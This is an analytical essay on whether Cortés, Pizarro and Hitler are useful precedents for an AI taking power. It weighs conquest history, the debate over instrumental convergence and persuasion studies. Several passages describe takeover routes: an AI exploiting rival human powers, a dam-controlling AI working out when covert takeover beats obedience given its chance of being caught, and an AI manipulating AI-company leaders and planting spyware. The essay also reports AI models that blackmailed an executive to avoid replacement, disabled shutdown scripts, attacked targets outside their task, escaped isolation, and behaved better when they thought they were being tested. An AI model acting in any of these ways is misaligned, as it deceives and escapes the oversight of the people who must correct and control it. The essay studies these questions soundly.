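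Barnett accepted that small groups with slight advantages can sometimes take over large areas, but he rejected the claim that slight advantages are often enough by themselves. Kokotajlo partly conceded and added the caveat "In times of chaos & disruption, at least" to his essay. He thought this weakened his argument only slightly, because civil wars and great-power wars are common. Barnett thought the caveat mattered much more, because anyone who applied the lesson to AI would now have to explain why the world would be in chaos when the AI tried to take over, and whatever caused the chaos might deserve more attention than the AI's cunning. He suggested studying whether an AI could create a pandemic.

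Kokotajlo's essay had relied on Wikipedia, so he then tested his claims by reading a 1,400-page nineteenth-century history of the two American conquests, writing down his predictions first. He gave an 80% probability that he would come to think Cortés had more than a 10% chance of winning without the disease. After reading the book, he put the chance at definitely more than 10% and possibly more than 50%. He later withdrew the caveat about chaos, saying that three long history books had supported his original claims.

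The predictions do not quite support the withdrawal. Ten per cent is a low threshold. If Cortés had a 20% chance without smallpox and a much better one with it, then disease contributed a great deal to his victory. For Peru, Kokotajlo had predicted that disease mattered mostly because it reduced the native armies and started a civil war. He therefore expected that Pizarro would have done just as well against a naturally smaller population that was also fighting a bloody civil war. He marked this prediction as correct, but it assumes the civil war, which is the kind of chaos the caveat described. His own scoring is therefore a reason to keep the caveat for Peru.

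### Whose victory was it?

The same reader who asked about failures warned Kokotajlo that such an old history was a poor guide, and recommended the historian Matthew Restall. Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003) rejects the idea that a few vastly outnumbered Spaniards quickly brought down great empires. Publishers Weekly, reviewing the book, describes the conquest he depicts as "in many respects a civil war between natives", because the Spaniards' Indian allies greatly outnumbered them. Hassig's *Mexico and the Spanish Conquest* (1993) similarly concludes that the conquest was less a Spanish victory than a victory of Indians over other Indians, which the Spaniards exploited.

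The most important allies came from Tlaxcala, a confederacy that had held out against the Aztecs for decades. A 2007 article from the magazine *Military History*, republished by HistoryNet, describes how the alliance began. Cortés marched into Tlaxcalan territory in 1519 with about 300 Spaniards and met a disciplined army. Within days, 50 of his men were dead and most of the others were wounded. The article estimates that his porters could have carried ammunition for only seven to twelve hours of hard fighting, and he had no way to get more. The Tlaxcalans could have defeated him just by surrounding him.

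The Tlaxcalans stopped fighting the Spaniards because the Aztecs had encircled Tlaxcala and were winning over or conquering its allies one at a time, and killing Cortés would not have changed that. They had also noticed how useful Spanish weapons could be. Winning a battle in Mexico usually required breaking the enemy's line, which was very difficult when both sides had the same arms. Spanish cannons, guns and crossbows could open a gap, but the Spaniards were too few to exploit it without Tlaxcalan troops. Together they could beat armies that neither could beat alone. In later battles the Tlaxcalans dressed a few Spaniards as Indians and hid them in their ranks until the Aztecs had committed themselves. By this account, the Spaniards made up no more than 1% of the forces that fought the Aztecs, and Tlaxcala won the war, though Spain took the credit.

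Fear may also have played a part in Tlaxcala's alliance with Cortés. Noticonquista's *La guerra según los indígenas conquistadores* (2021) agrees that Tlaxcala was stuck in an unfavourable stalemate, but argues that the Tlaxcalans and their neighbours would have beaten the Spaniards if the Spaniards had not started attacking civilians by surprise. If so, Cortés was a useful partner who was also dangerous to refuse.

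Historians also disagree about whether Montezuma was a hostage. Restall's *When Montezuma Met Cortés* (2018) argues that he was never a prisoner or a puppet, according to a review by Cañizares-Esguerra. In this version, Montezuma brought the Spaniards into his palaces as curiosities to add to his collection, and they stayed for nine months without governing anything. Grunberg (2022), reviewing the Spanish edition, objects that Restall cites no sources for this and that many witness statements in the archives contradict it. He also thinks Restall makes Cortés too passive, since Cortés quickly saw that many of the empire's subjects were ready to rebel and set about building alliances among them.

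The disagreement matters to Kokotajlo's argument because one of his reasons for discounting disease was that Cortés had ruled all Mexico for several months before smallpox arrived. If Restall is right, Cortés ruled nothing in those months, and Mexico is no precedent for governing through a captive. Grunberg, who appeals to witnesses, seems to have the stronger case that the emperor was imprisoned, but the emperor may still not have obeyed Cortés, so Peru is the safer example of rule through a hostage.

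Not all historians consider the allies the most important factor. Camilla Townsend's *Burying the White Gods* (2003) attacks the legend that the Aztecs took the Spaniards for gods, and argues that technology was decisive. She includes ships, navigation instruments, horses and printing presses as well as weapons. She also argues that the Aztecs recognised the technological gap at once and responded intelligently. Her account supports the first of Kokotajlo's causes but casts doubt on his second lesson, because if the gap was large, the conquest of Mexico does not show that a modest lead is enough.

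### An uprising with foreign partners

"A local uprising with foreign partners" describes fairly accurately who did the fighting in 1521. It fits the outcome less well, because the foreign partners ended up ruling the people they had helped. In Oxford University Press's *Native conquistadors* (2021), the archaeologist David Carballo traces this to a misunderstanding about empire. A dominant city in Mexico taxed its subjects and otherwise mostly left them to run their own affairs, whereas Spain was starting to build an empire that it controlled directly. Cortés's allies therefore expected a change only in who collected the taxes. The Tlaxcalans did better than most, and spent the rest of the century pressing Spain to respect their partial autonomy.

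Counting the Spaniards' local allies makes the odds more even. If about 1,000 Spaniards and 80,000 to 200,000 local warriors attacked 80,000 to 300,000 defenders, the two armies were roughly comparable in size. The final siege is then an example of a small group breaking a deadlock between two large powers and gaining control of both, rather than of a force defeating an enemy a thousand times its size.

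An AI could repeat that only under certain conditions. Human powers would have to be in a serious rivalry, with at least one of them thinking it was losing. The AI would have to offer something that could change the result. And its partners would have to misjudge what it would do after they had won, or think the risk worth taking. These conditions are more useful than the general claim that "a small force can win", because they are specific enough for people to look for each one in advance.

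This account weakens Kokotajlo's ratios more than his picture of an AI takeover. He had said from the start that allies were crucial, and people also do the fighting in his scenario of AI advisers. He also argued that a larger native population would not have stopped the Spaniards, because about half of the additional warriors would have joined them. When a commenter objected that Spain took much longer to control most of the population, he replied that the moment that matters is when the conquered lose any realistic chance of expelling the invaders. The Tlaxcalans could have got rid of Cortés most safely in 1519, when he had 250 men left and looked more useful than dangerous.

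### Which causes could recur

A precedent supports a forecast only as far as we know its causes and have reason to expect them again. The conquistadors' victories are hard to use as a precedent because historians still disagree about why they won, and each explanation implies something different about AI.

| Main cause of the conquest | What an AI would need | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Disease | A disaster that cripples people but leaves its own hardware running | It might have to cause the disaster itself, which takes more than skill at diplomacy |
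| Technology | A lead that people can't copy in time | Nobody knows how large the lead would have to be |
| Skill gained from experience | Intelligence that can replace experience | No AI has practised taking over a country |
| Rivalry among local powers | Human groups willing to use it against one another | Its partners might keep the ability to switch it off |

Kokotajlo recognised the problem about experience and suggested that greater intelligence might bring the same benefits as experience. That is possible, but Cortés can't be evidence for it, because Kokotajlo himself says Cortés won partly through experience.

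The Spaniards in Peru also owed much of their advantage to the Incas' ignorance. Before setting out, Pizarro had questioned Cortés, while the Incas had heard nothing about the fall of the Aztecs. They let Pizarro pass their forts, came unarmed to the meeting, and went on obeying Atahualpa after his capture. Kokotajlo himself later contrasted them with the Japanese of the 1850s, who learned from the Dutch that an American fleet was coming and kept their ruler well away from its commander. He did not think this was the main reason Japan kept its independence, but the contrast suggests that some of the conquistadors' methods stop working once people have heard of them. People now know about Cortés, and many have read about AI takeover, so an AI could not count on the same ignorance, though it might still surprise them with new methods.

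*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* gave a 40% chance that misaligned AI would disempower humanity if it had already escaped control, sought power and caused at least a trillion dollars of damage. Kokotajlo has also used his precedents to argue that this is too low, because it assumes that a conqueror must be stronger than everyone else combined. The conquistadors are good evidence against that assumption, and anyone who relied on it should raise their estimate. The precedents don't show how much to raise it, because that depends on how often an AI would find a divided opponent, a decisive advantage and allies who misjudged it.

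## Whether an AI would want power as usurpers do

Cortés clearly wanted power, since he sailed to Mexico without permission and defeated the men who came to arrest him. An AI might not want it, and critics of the analogy complain that writers who cite conquerors and dictators to show what an AI could do assume without argument that an AI would be ambitious too.

### Ambition as a product of evolution

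The psychologist Steven Pinker argues in *Enlightenment Now* (2018) that an intelligent AI would not necessarily want power. In an extract published by Popular Science as *We're told to fear robots*, he rejects the argument that because humans used their intelligence to domesticate or exterminate other animals, and technologically advanced societies enslaved or annihilated less advanced ones, a super-smart AI would do the same to us. Pinker thinks this confuses intelligence with motivation. Intelligence is the ability to find new means to a goal, and the goal has to come from somewhere else. Humans got goals such as dominating rivals and amassing resources from natural selection, which is a competitive process. No law, he writes, turns intelligent agents into "ruthless conquistadors", and a designed mind could just as easily resemble the shmoos, comic-strip creatures who use their ingenuity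 to barbecue themselves for people to eat.

Pinker repeated the argument in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, an essay for a collection on AI, replacing the conquistadors with "megalomaniacs". The editor's introduction to the essay quotes his best-known version of the complaint, that AI dystopias "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence".

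The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun came to the same view in 2019, in Scientific American's *Don’t Fear the Terminator*. They compare intelligence to horns or claws, which help an animal survive but do not make it want to dominate. They argue that AI systems never went through natural selection, so they did not need to evolve a survival instinct. They also point to other intelligent animals, such as orangutans, which live mostly alone, and Asian elephants, whose females live in close cooperative groups without clear hierarchies while the males fight over mates. Dominance therefore seems to be linked more to testosterone than to intelligence, and even among humans the people who seek power are rarely the cleverest.

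*The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, an essay on Dwarkesh Patel's website, also supports that last point. It observes that physicists do not run the world, and that today's systems get smarter by training on valuable tasks such as coding, which has little to do with power. But it grants that a digital mind could have whatever skills and drives Donald Trump has. One reader added that extreme power depends on several traits besides intelligence, including a desire for power. An AI could have that desire, but its intelligence is not a reason to expect it.

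Pinker, Zador and LeCun are right about this, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, one of the best-known writers on AI risk, agrees with them. *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) argues that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Pinker infers that an AI need not want to harm us, while Bostrom infers that we cannot count on a clever AI to care about us either.

Natural selection might still shape AI systems. *The Selfish Machine*, a philosophy paper, describes optimists as believing that an evolved intelligence from a distant galaxy might threaten us but one we made ourselves would not. Dan Hendrycks disputed this in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He argued that companies will copy the systems that get results and drop the rest, and that this competition could favour selfish ones. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) calls it strange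 that natural selection gets so little attention in the debate on AI risk, given how good it is at producing pests that people cannot get rid of. Smallpox is the only human disease that people have eradicated. For now, though, developers and customers choose which AI systems survive, and they have reasons to choose obedient ones, much as dog breeders chose tame dogs. Hendrycks's argument would be much stronger if AI systems began to copy themselves without anyone's approval.

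### What the critics have said since

LeCun has kept to his position. In a post reported in The Decoder's *'Apex species'*, he wrote while he was Meta's chief AI scientist that humans would remain in control of smarter machines because equating intelligence with dominance is a mistake. In another post, which Futurism quoted, he noted that political, business and military leaders often have staff smarter than themselves, and asked why anyone should feel threatened by leading smarter machines. He explained human hierarchies by inborn drives for dominance or submission, and expected AI assistants to have hardwired drives too.

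The comparison with staff is less comforting than he intended, because officers and officials are the people who carry out coups, and a leader with smarter subordinates is safe only while they keep obeying. If an AI's obedience comes from a drive that engineers install, its safety depends on their knowing how to install it, which Bales lists as an unsolved problem.

Pinker has been blunter. In a 2022 debate with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, he still objected to the idea of a tool with an "alpha-male lust for domination". Readers of *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*, a forum post about the exchange, complained that he showed no familiarity with instrumental convergence. In 2023, Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* quoted his charge that discussions of existential threats from AI are "unmoored from evolutionary biology, cognitive psychology,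 real AI" and much else.

In September 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) declined and maintained that most of the doom scenarios are preposterous. According to ITHome's Chinese summary of the letter, *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, he conceded that he had underestimated how capable language models would become and had not foreseen how recklessly companies would release them. He also counted bioterrorism, cyberattacks and poorly constrained AI agents among the dangers he takes seriously. Such an agent could do great harm without any alpha-male psychology, so he is closer to his opponents than the word "preposterous" suggests.

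Alexander replied in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that Pinker had doubted at several stages that language models would get much smarter, and that they had got smarter each time. This is a fair criticism of Pinker's forecasts, but it does not address his point about motives, since greater capability does not have to make a system more ambitious.

Pinker returned to the subject in November with *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), which opens with the darker ending of "AI 2027", a forecast that Alexander co-wrote. In that ending, an AI covers the prairies with factories and then kills the remaining humans because they are "too much of an impediment". The objection from human motives fits this story poorly, because the AI has no rivals to humiliate, takes no pleasure in ruling, and kills people because they are in the way of something else it is doing.

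### How a modest goal can make power useful

The main reply to Pinker and LeCun accepts that an AI would have no inborn drive to dominate, but holds that it could seek power anyway because power would help it achieve its goals. Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that even a robot built to play chess would, without special precautions, resist being switched off and try to acquire resources. Bostrom's 2012 paper named this thesis instrumental convergence and listed several such means, including staying in existence, keeping one's present goals and acquiring resources. Quillette quotes Stuart Russell, another computer scientist, on the need to stay in existence: "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead."

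One of Pinker's own examples, an AI whose goal is to maintain the water level behind a dam, illustrates the reasoning. Suppose this AI does nothing else and judges every action by that goal.

1. The system picks whichever action gives the best chance that the water will stay at the right level.
2. If somebody switches it off, it can't adjust the gates. Staying on therefore improves the chance.
3. The operators might one day give it a different target. Judged by the present target, it is better if they can't.
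4. Floods from upstream and power cuts could defeat it. Control of the upstream dams would help, as would spare generators, and money would help to get both.
5. No amount of control makes success certain, so a little more control is nearly always worth something.
6. People who want the water or the money for other purposes are now obstacles.

Pinker answers such stories by saying that a brilliant AI would not make elementary blunders about what people meant. But no step in this story involves a misunderstanding. The system may know perfectly well that the operators would be horrified, just as a confidence trickster can understand what his victims want without wanting it for them.

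The argument does assume that the attempt is worth the risk, and some invented numbers show how much depends on that. Say the system has a 90% chance of keeping the water level steady for ten years if it obeys its operators, and a 98% chance if it secretly takes over the upstream dams. If the operators catch it trying, they switch it off and it fails completely. With *d* as the chance of being caught, the takeover is the better choice only if

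(1 − *d*) × 0.98 > 0.90

which holds when *d* is below about 8%. Now suppose that obedience already gives a 99.9% chance of success and that the takeover would raise it to 99.95%. The system should then obey unless its chance of being caught is below about one in 2,000.

So a modest goal gives an AI some reason to seek power, but that reason can be weak. Most people would find power useful for something but never attempt a coup, partly because they can get most of what they want by working and trading, at far less risk. The calculation also shows why ability matters even if Pinker is right that it is separate from motivation. A system that operators would catch half the time would serve its goal better by obeying them, but if they would hardly ever catch it, the same goal would favour disobeying. Good behaviour in a weak system is therefore poor evidence of how a much stronger one would behave.

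### Doubts about instrumental convergence

A real system might not judge every action by a single goal, and Bales notes several ways the argument could fail on this point. Training might give AI systems something like moral rules about which means they may use, so that they would refuse to steal however useful the money was. A system clever enough to seize power might also be able to reflect on its reasons and come to care about people. Some philosophers go further and deny that a machine without a body or a place in a social world can pursue goals at all, because nothing matters to it. Bales thinks this objection should change our views somewhat but doubts that it is decisive.

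Yudkowsky and Soares treat the question of whether a machine really wants anything as a matter of words. They say that whether Stockfish, a leading chess program, "wants" to win is between you and your dictionary. The Hinternet's *Consciousness Still Matters* objects that the answer affects what we should predict. Stockfish finds winning moves as reliably as if it wanted to win, but it has never tried to stop an opponent from unplugging the computer, because its search covers only moves on the board. To predict what a system will do, we need to know how much of the world its pursuit of a goal takes in, whether or not it has feelings. An AI agent that can send emails and run programs can act on much more of the world than Stockfish can.

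Other researchers have tried to prove that power-seeking is typical. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner et al., 2021) showed that in certain environments the best strategy for most possible goals is one that keeps options open. For example, an agent might be able to let itself be switched off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. If its preferences are drawn at random, each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be its favourite, so staying on is the better choice three times out of four. If staying on leads to 99 outcomes, that rises to 99 times out of 100.

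The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show* (2024) that results of this kind are not enough to support the case for catastrophe. The example illustrates some of the gaps. It concerns an agent that always finds the best strategy, whereas real systems make mistakes and follow habits from their training. It also draws preferences at random, which developers don't do. Most importantly, "power" in the example means having more outcomes to choose from, so staying switched on counts as power even though it is very far from disempowering humanity.

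Dmitri Gallow, also a philosopher, used decision theory to test Bostrom's list in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024). He too imagined an agent with randomly chosen desires, and asked which choices it would tend to favour. He found that it would tend to leave less to chance, preserve its own desires and prefer choices that leave it more choices later. He found no such tendency towards the other items on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources. He concluded that instrumental rationality gives at best weak support to the prediction of catastrophe.

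Someone who fears a takeover can reply that no company builds an AI with random goals. Companies train systems to finish projects and earn money, and resources help with nearly all such work. That seems right, but companies also train systems to follow instructions and stop when told, which supports the sceptic. Once we stop assuming that goals are random, we can conclude very little from the theorems and have to look at how trained systems behave.

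### Three motives that look alike from outside

People who stage coups have quite different aims. Some want to rule, while others want something that ruling would help them get, as the Mamluks did when they killed a sultan who was threatening to purge their leaders. Still others exceed their orders to do what they see as their job. In September 1931, for example, officers of Japan's Kwantung Army blew up a stretch of railway in Manchuria, blamed it on the Chinese and began an occupation that the government in Tokyo had not authorised.

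| Motive | What it would look like in an AI |
|---|---|
| Wanting to rule | It seeks control even when control helps with none of its tasks |
| Wanting something that ruling would help with | It seeks control, or resists losing it, to protect itself or a goal |
| Overstepping limits to finish a task | It breaks rules on the way to a result somebody asked for, then stops |

Pinker disputes that an AI would desire to rule, whereas the instrumental convergence argument is about seeking power as a means to other goals. Neither side has said much about AI systems overstepping their authority, although much of the recent evidence concerns this behavior.

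### What AI models have done in tests

The best-known experiment on whether models will act against the people they are supposed to serve is Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), which tested 16 models from several companies in fictional workplaces. In one scenario, a model that handled a firm's email had the goal of promoting American competitiveness. The emails showed that the firm was changing direction, that an executive planned to replace the model that afternoon, and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

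In other versions of the experiment, some models acted against the firm when they faced only a threat of replacement or only a conflict of goals, but they rarely did so when they faced neither. Explicit instructions not to do such things reduced the blackmail but did not end it, with the rate falling from 96% to 37% in one comparison. These results bear on whether an AI would want power as a means to something else, since the models used leverage to avoid replacement or to protect a goal the researchers had given them. None of the models tried to take over the firm.

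*Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), by researchers at Palisade Research, reports behavior that comes closer to overstepping. Models worked through simple problems on a computer, and a message warned them that it would shut down before they had finished. Several models sometimes disabled the shutdown script so they could continue, even when instructed not to interfere with it. In the most extreme case, a model did so in 97% of runs.

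Conflicting instructions may explain this behavior better than an instinct for survival. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind reran an early version of the test and suspected that the models had been told both to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown. When they stated clearly that the shutdown took priority, the models they tested complied, which suggests that those models had been trying to finish the work. This is reassuring about the models' motives, but less so about whether people could stop them after giving slightly unclear instructions.

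In a more recent test, Britain's AI Security Institute placed a stronger system, a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, in a simulated network with the company's filters against dangerous cyber work switched off. The Next Web (September 2026) reported the results in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*. In 29.2% of runs, without being asked to, the model completed a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people will install) on targets outside the scope of its task. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did the same in 6.3% of runs. The difference may reflect greater skill as much as greater willingness, because the figures include only completed attacks.

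### What artificial scenarios can show

Each of these experiments shows that models can behave in a particular way, and researchers can learn what prompts the behaviour by changing one condition at a time. The percentages are weak evidence of how often models misbehave in ordinary use, because Anthropic's researchers had deliberately closed off the harmless ways for a model to reach its goal. They knew of no case of such misbehaviour in real deployments.

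A model may also behave differently when it thinks a scenario is a test. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of runs when it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5% when it stated that it was being tested. The model may behave well when it suspects that someone is watching, in which case tests make models look safer than they are. But it might also write "this is real" because it is going along with a dramatic story. We cannot tell from the experiment which explanation is correct.

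*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the AI Security Institute, urges caution about research on scheming AI. It compares that research to the attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes, when researchers relied on striking anecdotes and read human intentions into the animals' behavior. This is similar to Pinker's complaint, but directed at experimenters. The criticism is stronger against claims about what a model wanted than against counts of what it did, and a company that deploys a model bears the consequences of what it does.

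Evidence from outside such scenarios has also begun to appear. In his essay for the AI collection, Pinker could still write that no AI program had "made a move toward taking over the lab". Singal recounts in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony* that in July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, escaped and attacked the company Hugging Face.

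Two months later OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters (September 2026), relaying a Wall Street Journal report, wrote that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Singal takes the decision as a sign that the largest AI companies seem to admit they may have a problem. The decision is stronger evidence than a statement of concern would be, because OpenAI gave up a product launch. But going outside its authorised scope could mean anything from editing a file that the user had not mentioned to breaking into another firm's servers. The report does not show that the model wanted power, either for its own sake or as a means to something else.

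None of this evidence suggests that AI systems want to rule, so it doesn't contradict Pinker and LeCun's main point. The experiments give some support to the idea that models will use leverage to protect a goal, in situations that researchers designed to elicit that behavior. The evidence for overstepping is the strongest because it comes from both artificial tests and a company's decision about a real product.

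Overstepping can shift power even when nobody intends it to, though it may sound like the mildest of the three motives. The officers in Manchuria did not set out to govern Japan, but their superiors found it easier to accept what they had done than to reverse it, and civilian control over the army weakened. An AI that exceeds its limits to finish one task has no reason to keep what it gained once the task is done. It can still end up keeping those gains if the task has no natural end, like keeping a reservoir at the right level, or if people don't take back the access it took.

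## Rising from obscurity by persuasion

An AI seeking power without robots, weapons or an official post would have to begin by persuading people to help it. Hitler is the usual precedent. In 1919 he was an obscure corporal who had just discovered that he could hold a beer-hall audience's attention, and fourteen years later he was chancellor of Germany. Writers who cite him assume that his speaking explains his rise and that an AI could speak at least as well. Social scientists have tested part of the first assumption, and experimenters have begun to test the second.

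### Hitler as the least an AI could do

Scott Alexander's *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016) answers the objection that a single superintelligence is only a program on a computer, as helpless as one human dropped among lions. Alexander replied that the AI would have a whole civilisation around it to manipulate. He treated persuasion as a skill, which a far more capable mind should have more of than the "charming sociopaths" who win followers without normal human emotions. Since Hitler had used oratory and an understanding of people's prejudices to take over a continent, Alexander saw no reason to expect less from a superintelligence. He called Hitler a "lower-bound" on how bad superintelligent persuaders could be. His lower bound for programmers was Satoshi Nakamoto, the unidentified inventor of Bitcoin, who published a design on an internet forum and became a multibillionaire.

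"Take over a continent" covers three achievements. Hitler built a party, gained control of the German state, and then used its army to conquer much of Europe, including Poland and France. His example therefore gives a lower bound on what persuasion can achieve only to the extent that persuasion gave him the party and the state.

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* instead imagines an AI that backs ambitious people. It would choose a "portfolio of human proxies", help each of them try to take over a country, and put more effort into those who made progress. The essay argues that this route must be possible because people have already taken it, but doesn't predict that an AI would use it, since it would probably have faster ones.

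The essay is a reply to a friend who thinks the market for power is mostly efficient. In finance, a market is efficient when prices already reflect what traders know, so nobody can keep making money from a familiar trick. If power works the same way, ambitious people are already using every easy method of winning followers, and their rivals have learned to counter them. The friend says that software can be secure one minute and hacked the next, whereas people notice that something odd is happening, even if they can't explain it, and push back.

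The essay replies that this market has failed before, when political geniuses emerged in troubled times. An AI could wait for such times, as Lenin did, or help to bring them about, and AI might cause a crisis anyway by putting many people out of work. Both sides expect persuasion to achieve little in a stable society, but they disagree about how easily an AI could find or create an unstable one.

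Germany in the 1920s at first fits the friend's view. Police arrested Hitler in November 1923 after a failed coup in Munich, and in prison he decided to seek power through elections. Soon after his release he gave an inflammatory speech. Within two weeks the Bavarian government banned him from speaking in public, and many other German states did the same. The authorities had adapted successfully. While Bavaria's ban lasted, attendance at Nazi meetings fell and the party did badly in state elections. Bavaria lifted the ban in March 1927 because the party no longer looked dangerous.

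### What Hitler's speeches achieved

In *Examining a Most Likely Case for Strong Campaign Effects*, the political scientists Selb and Munzert (2018) counted 455 public appearances by Hitler between March 1927 and the election of March 1933, with a total attendance of at least 4.5 million. During those years, the Nazi party's share of the vote rose from less than 3% in May 1928 to more than 37% in July 1932. If the speeches caused this rise, the Nazi vote should have grown faster in the places where Hitler spoke.

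A direct comparison of visited and unvisited places would mislead, because the party chose where to send him. He tended to go to populous areas, where the Nazis usually did worse for other reasons. Selb and Munzert therefore estimated how likely each of about 1,000 counties and towns was to receive a visit. They used its size, its previous Nazi vote, the closeness of the contest, the strength of the local party, the distance to an airfield, and whether Joseph Goebbels, the party's other leading speaker, had also appeared there. They matched visited places with unvisited ones that had been about equally likely to get a visit, and then compared how the vote had changed in each. Statisticians call this method difference-in-differences:

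effect of a visit = change in the vote where Hitler spoke − change in the vote in the matched place

To take an invented example, suppose the Nazi vote share rose from 10% to 25% in a county that Hitler visited, and from 8% to 22% in a matched county he did not visit. The visited county gained 15 points, but it would probably have gained 14 without him, so the visit added about one point.

The study covers five national parliamentary elections and both rounds of the 1932 presidential election. Most of its estimates of the effect of Hitler's visits lie within one percentage point of zero, and hardly any are statistically significant. Between 1930 and July 1932, when the Nazis made their greatest gains, their vote grew slightly less in the places Hitler visited than in matched places he did not. The party gained no more from huge rallies than from small ones, or from three visits than from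 one.

The exception was the presidential runoff of April 1932, when Hitler's speeches did move some voters in a short, intense and one-sided campaign. The incumbent, Paul von Hindenburg, had won 49.5% in the first round to Hitler's 30.1%. Hindenburg limited the runoff campaign to six days and did not take part. Hitler chartered an aeroplane and made 21 appearances across the country, up to five in a day. He gained more than two million votes between the rounds, and the analysis attributes some of them to his visits, though far too few to have changed the result.

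Some of the effect of Hitler's campaign visits may have come from intimidation rather than persuasion. His visits before the 1930 election lowered turnout by 2.4 percentage points, which tended to hurt the Communists and left the Nazi vote unchanged. Selb and Munzert connect this drop with the organised violence that accompanied Nazi events and intimidated opponents. An AI in a chat window could not intimidate opponents this way unless it had already recruited people willing to be violent.

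A comparison between places can't detect an effect of the speeches on the whole country at once, for instance through newspapers. Selb and Munzert doubt that this effect was large, because public media were mostly hostile to Hitler and the Nazis' own national paper sold few copies. They also point out that the speeches may have raised money or attracted party members without changing many votes. The data start in 1927, which is a bigger limitation for studying a rise from obscurity. By then Hitler had led his party for years, and he had become its leader largely because he was its best speaker. The study is good evidence that his speeches did not win the elections of the early 1930s, but it doesn't show whether he would have had a party to lead without them. An AI with no followers would be at that earlier stage.

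### Radio, marches and the Depression

Control of the radio seems to have mattered more to Nazi support than Hitler's talent as a speaker. *Radio and the Rise of The Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) found that while the Weimar government broadcast political news in its own favour, the party's popularity grew more slowly in areas with access to radio. This effect reversed within five weeks of Hitler's appointment as chancellor, when the Nazis took over the stations. The party had the same leader throughout, but it now controlled an institution that had worked against it.

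Even with the state behind it, Nazi broadcasting was most effective where anti-Semitism had historically been strong, and it reduced support for anti-Semitic policies where anti-Semitism had been weak. In *Going Viral*, Caesmann, Caprettini and colleagues (2025) found a similar split in the effects of Nazi marches in Hamburg in 1932, using results from 622 voting precincts in six elections. Marches won votes, mainly where the party was already strong, but they could also repel voters. They also report that the effects spread between neighbourhoods along social ties, which they inferred from how the 1918 influenza had moved through the city.

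The Hamburg results qualify the finding that Hitler's speeches had almost no effect. Propaganda can sway many people and still leave average support nearly unchanged if it attracts some and drives others away. Such propaganda would be of little use to an AI that needed a majority, but it could help one that needed a few thousand committed followers.

Hitler was much the same speaker in 1928 as in 1932, so his talent can't explain why the Nazi vote grew more than tenfold between those years. His freedom to speak explains some of the growth at most, although Prussia, the largest state, did not lift its ban until November 1928. The Depression is a much more likely explanation. The party won 18% in September 1930, after unemployment had begun to rise, and doubled that share in less than two years as unemployment rose further. Selb and Munzert also mention weak institutions, voters who had lost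 their attachment to the established parties, and a lack of support for democracy among the elite and the public. Hitler did not create the discontent he exploited, though his gifts may help to explain why the Nazis gained from the crisis and other nationalists did not.

### The few people who had to be persuaded

Hitler became chancellor through persuasion as well as votes. The Nazis never won a majority in a free election, and in November 1932 their share fell to 33%. President Hindenburg refused to appoint Hitler in August 1932 and again in November. Franz von Papen, a conservative former chancellor who wanted to bring down his successor, then negotiated a coalition with Hitler and helped persuade Hindenburg, who was 85, to accept it. The new cabinet contained only two other Nazis, and the conservatives who held most of its seats expected to control Hitler. By July 1933 he had banned every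 party except his own.

The persuasion that made Hitler chancellor in January 1933 took place in private, among a handful of people, and Papen did much of it. Hitler's following gave them a reason to bargain with him, but his oratory did not win over Hindenburg. The case is a better precedent for an AI that persuades a few people who already hold power than for one that persuades the masses.

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* suggests that an AI would first target the heads of AI companies, who expect AI to turn out well and are biased towards things they helped to create. A company under the AI's influence could hide spyware in the code that its models write for customers, and could reach almost a billion people through its chatbot. In this scenario, the AI needs to deceive one person thoroughly, perhaps over months of daily conversation. The experiments on AI persuasion instead test how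 well AI can change ordinary people's minds in a single conversation.

### AI against champion persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a persuader, typically for about 14 minutes, and then rated the proposal again. The persuader was either an AI model or a human, and the researchers did not tell participants which. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

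The human persuaders ranged from ordinary online workers to world champion debaters. The table's middle column shows how far each group moved opinion compared with the control conversation.

| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
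| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

The debaters chose the issues themselves, had three weeks' notice and about eight paid hours for research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Of the 56 debaters, 43 returned for a second round after two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. The tool let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what the AI would have written at any point in their old conversations. They then moved opinion by 9.7 points, an improvement small enough to be due to chance, and the AI still moved it by 4.1 points more. None of the 275 humans in these two rounds had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

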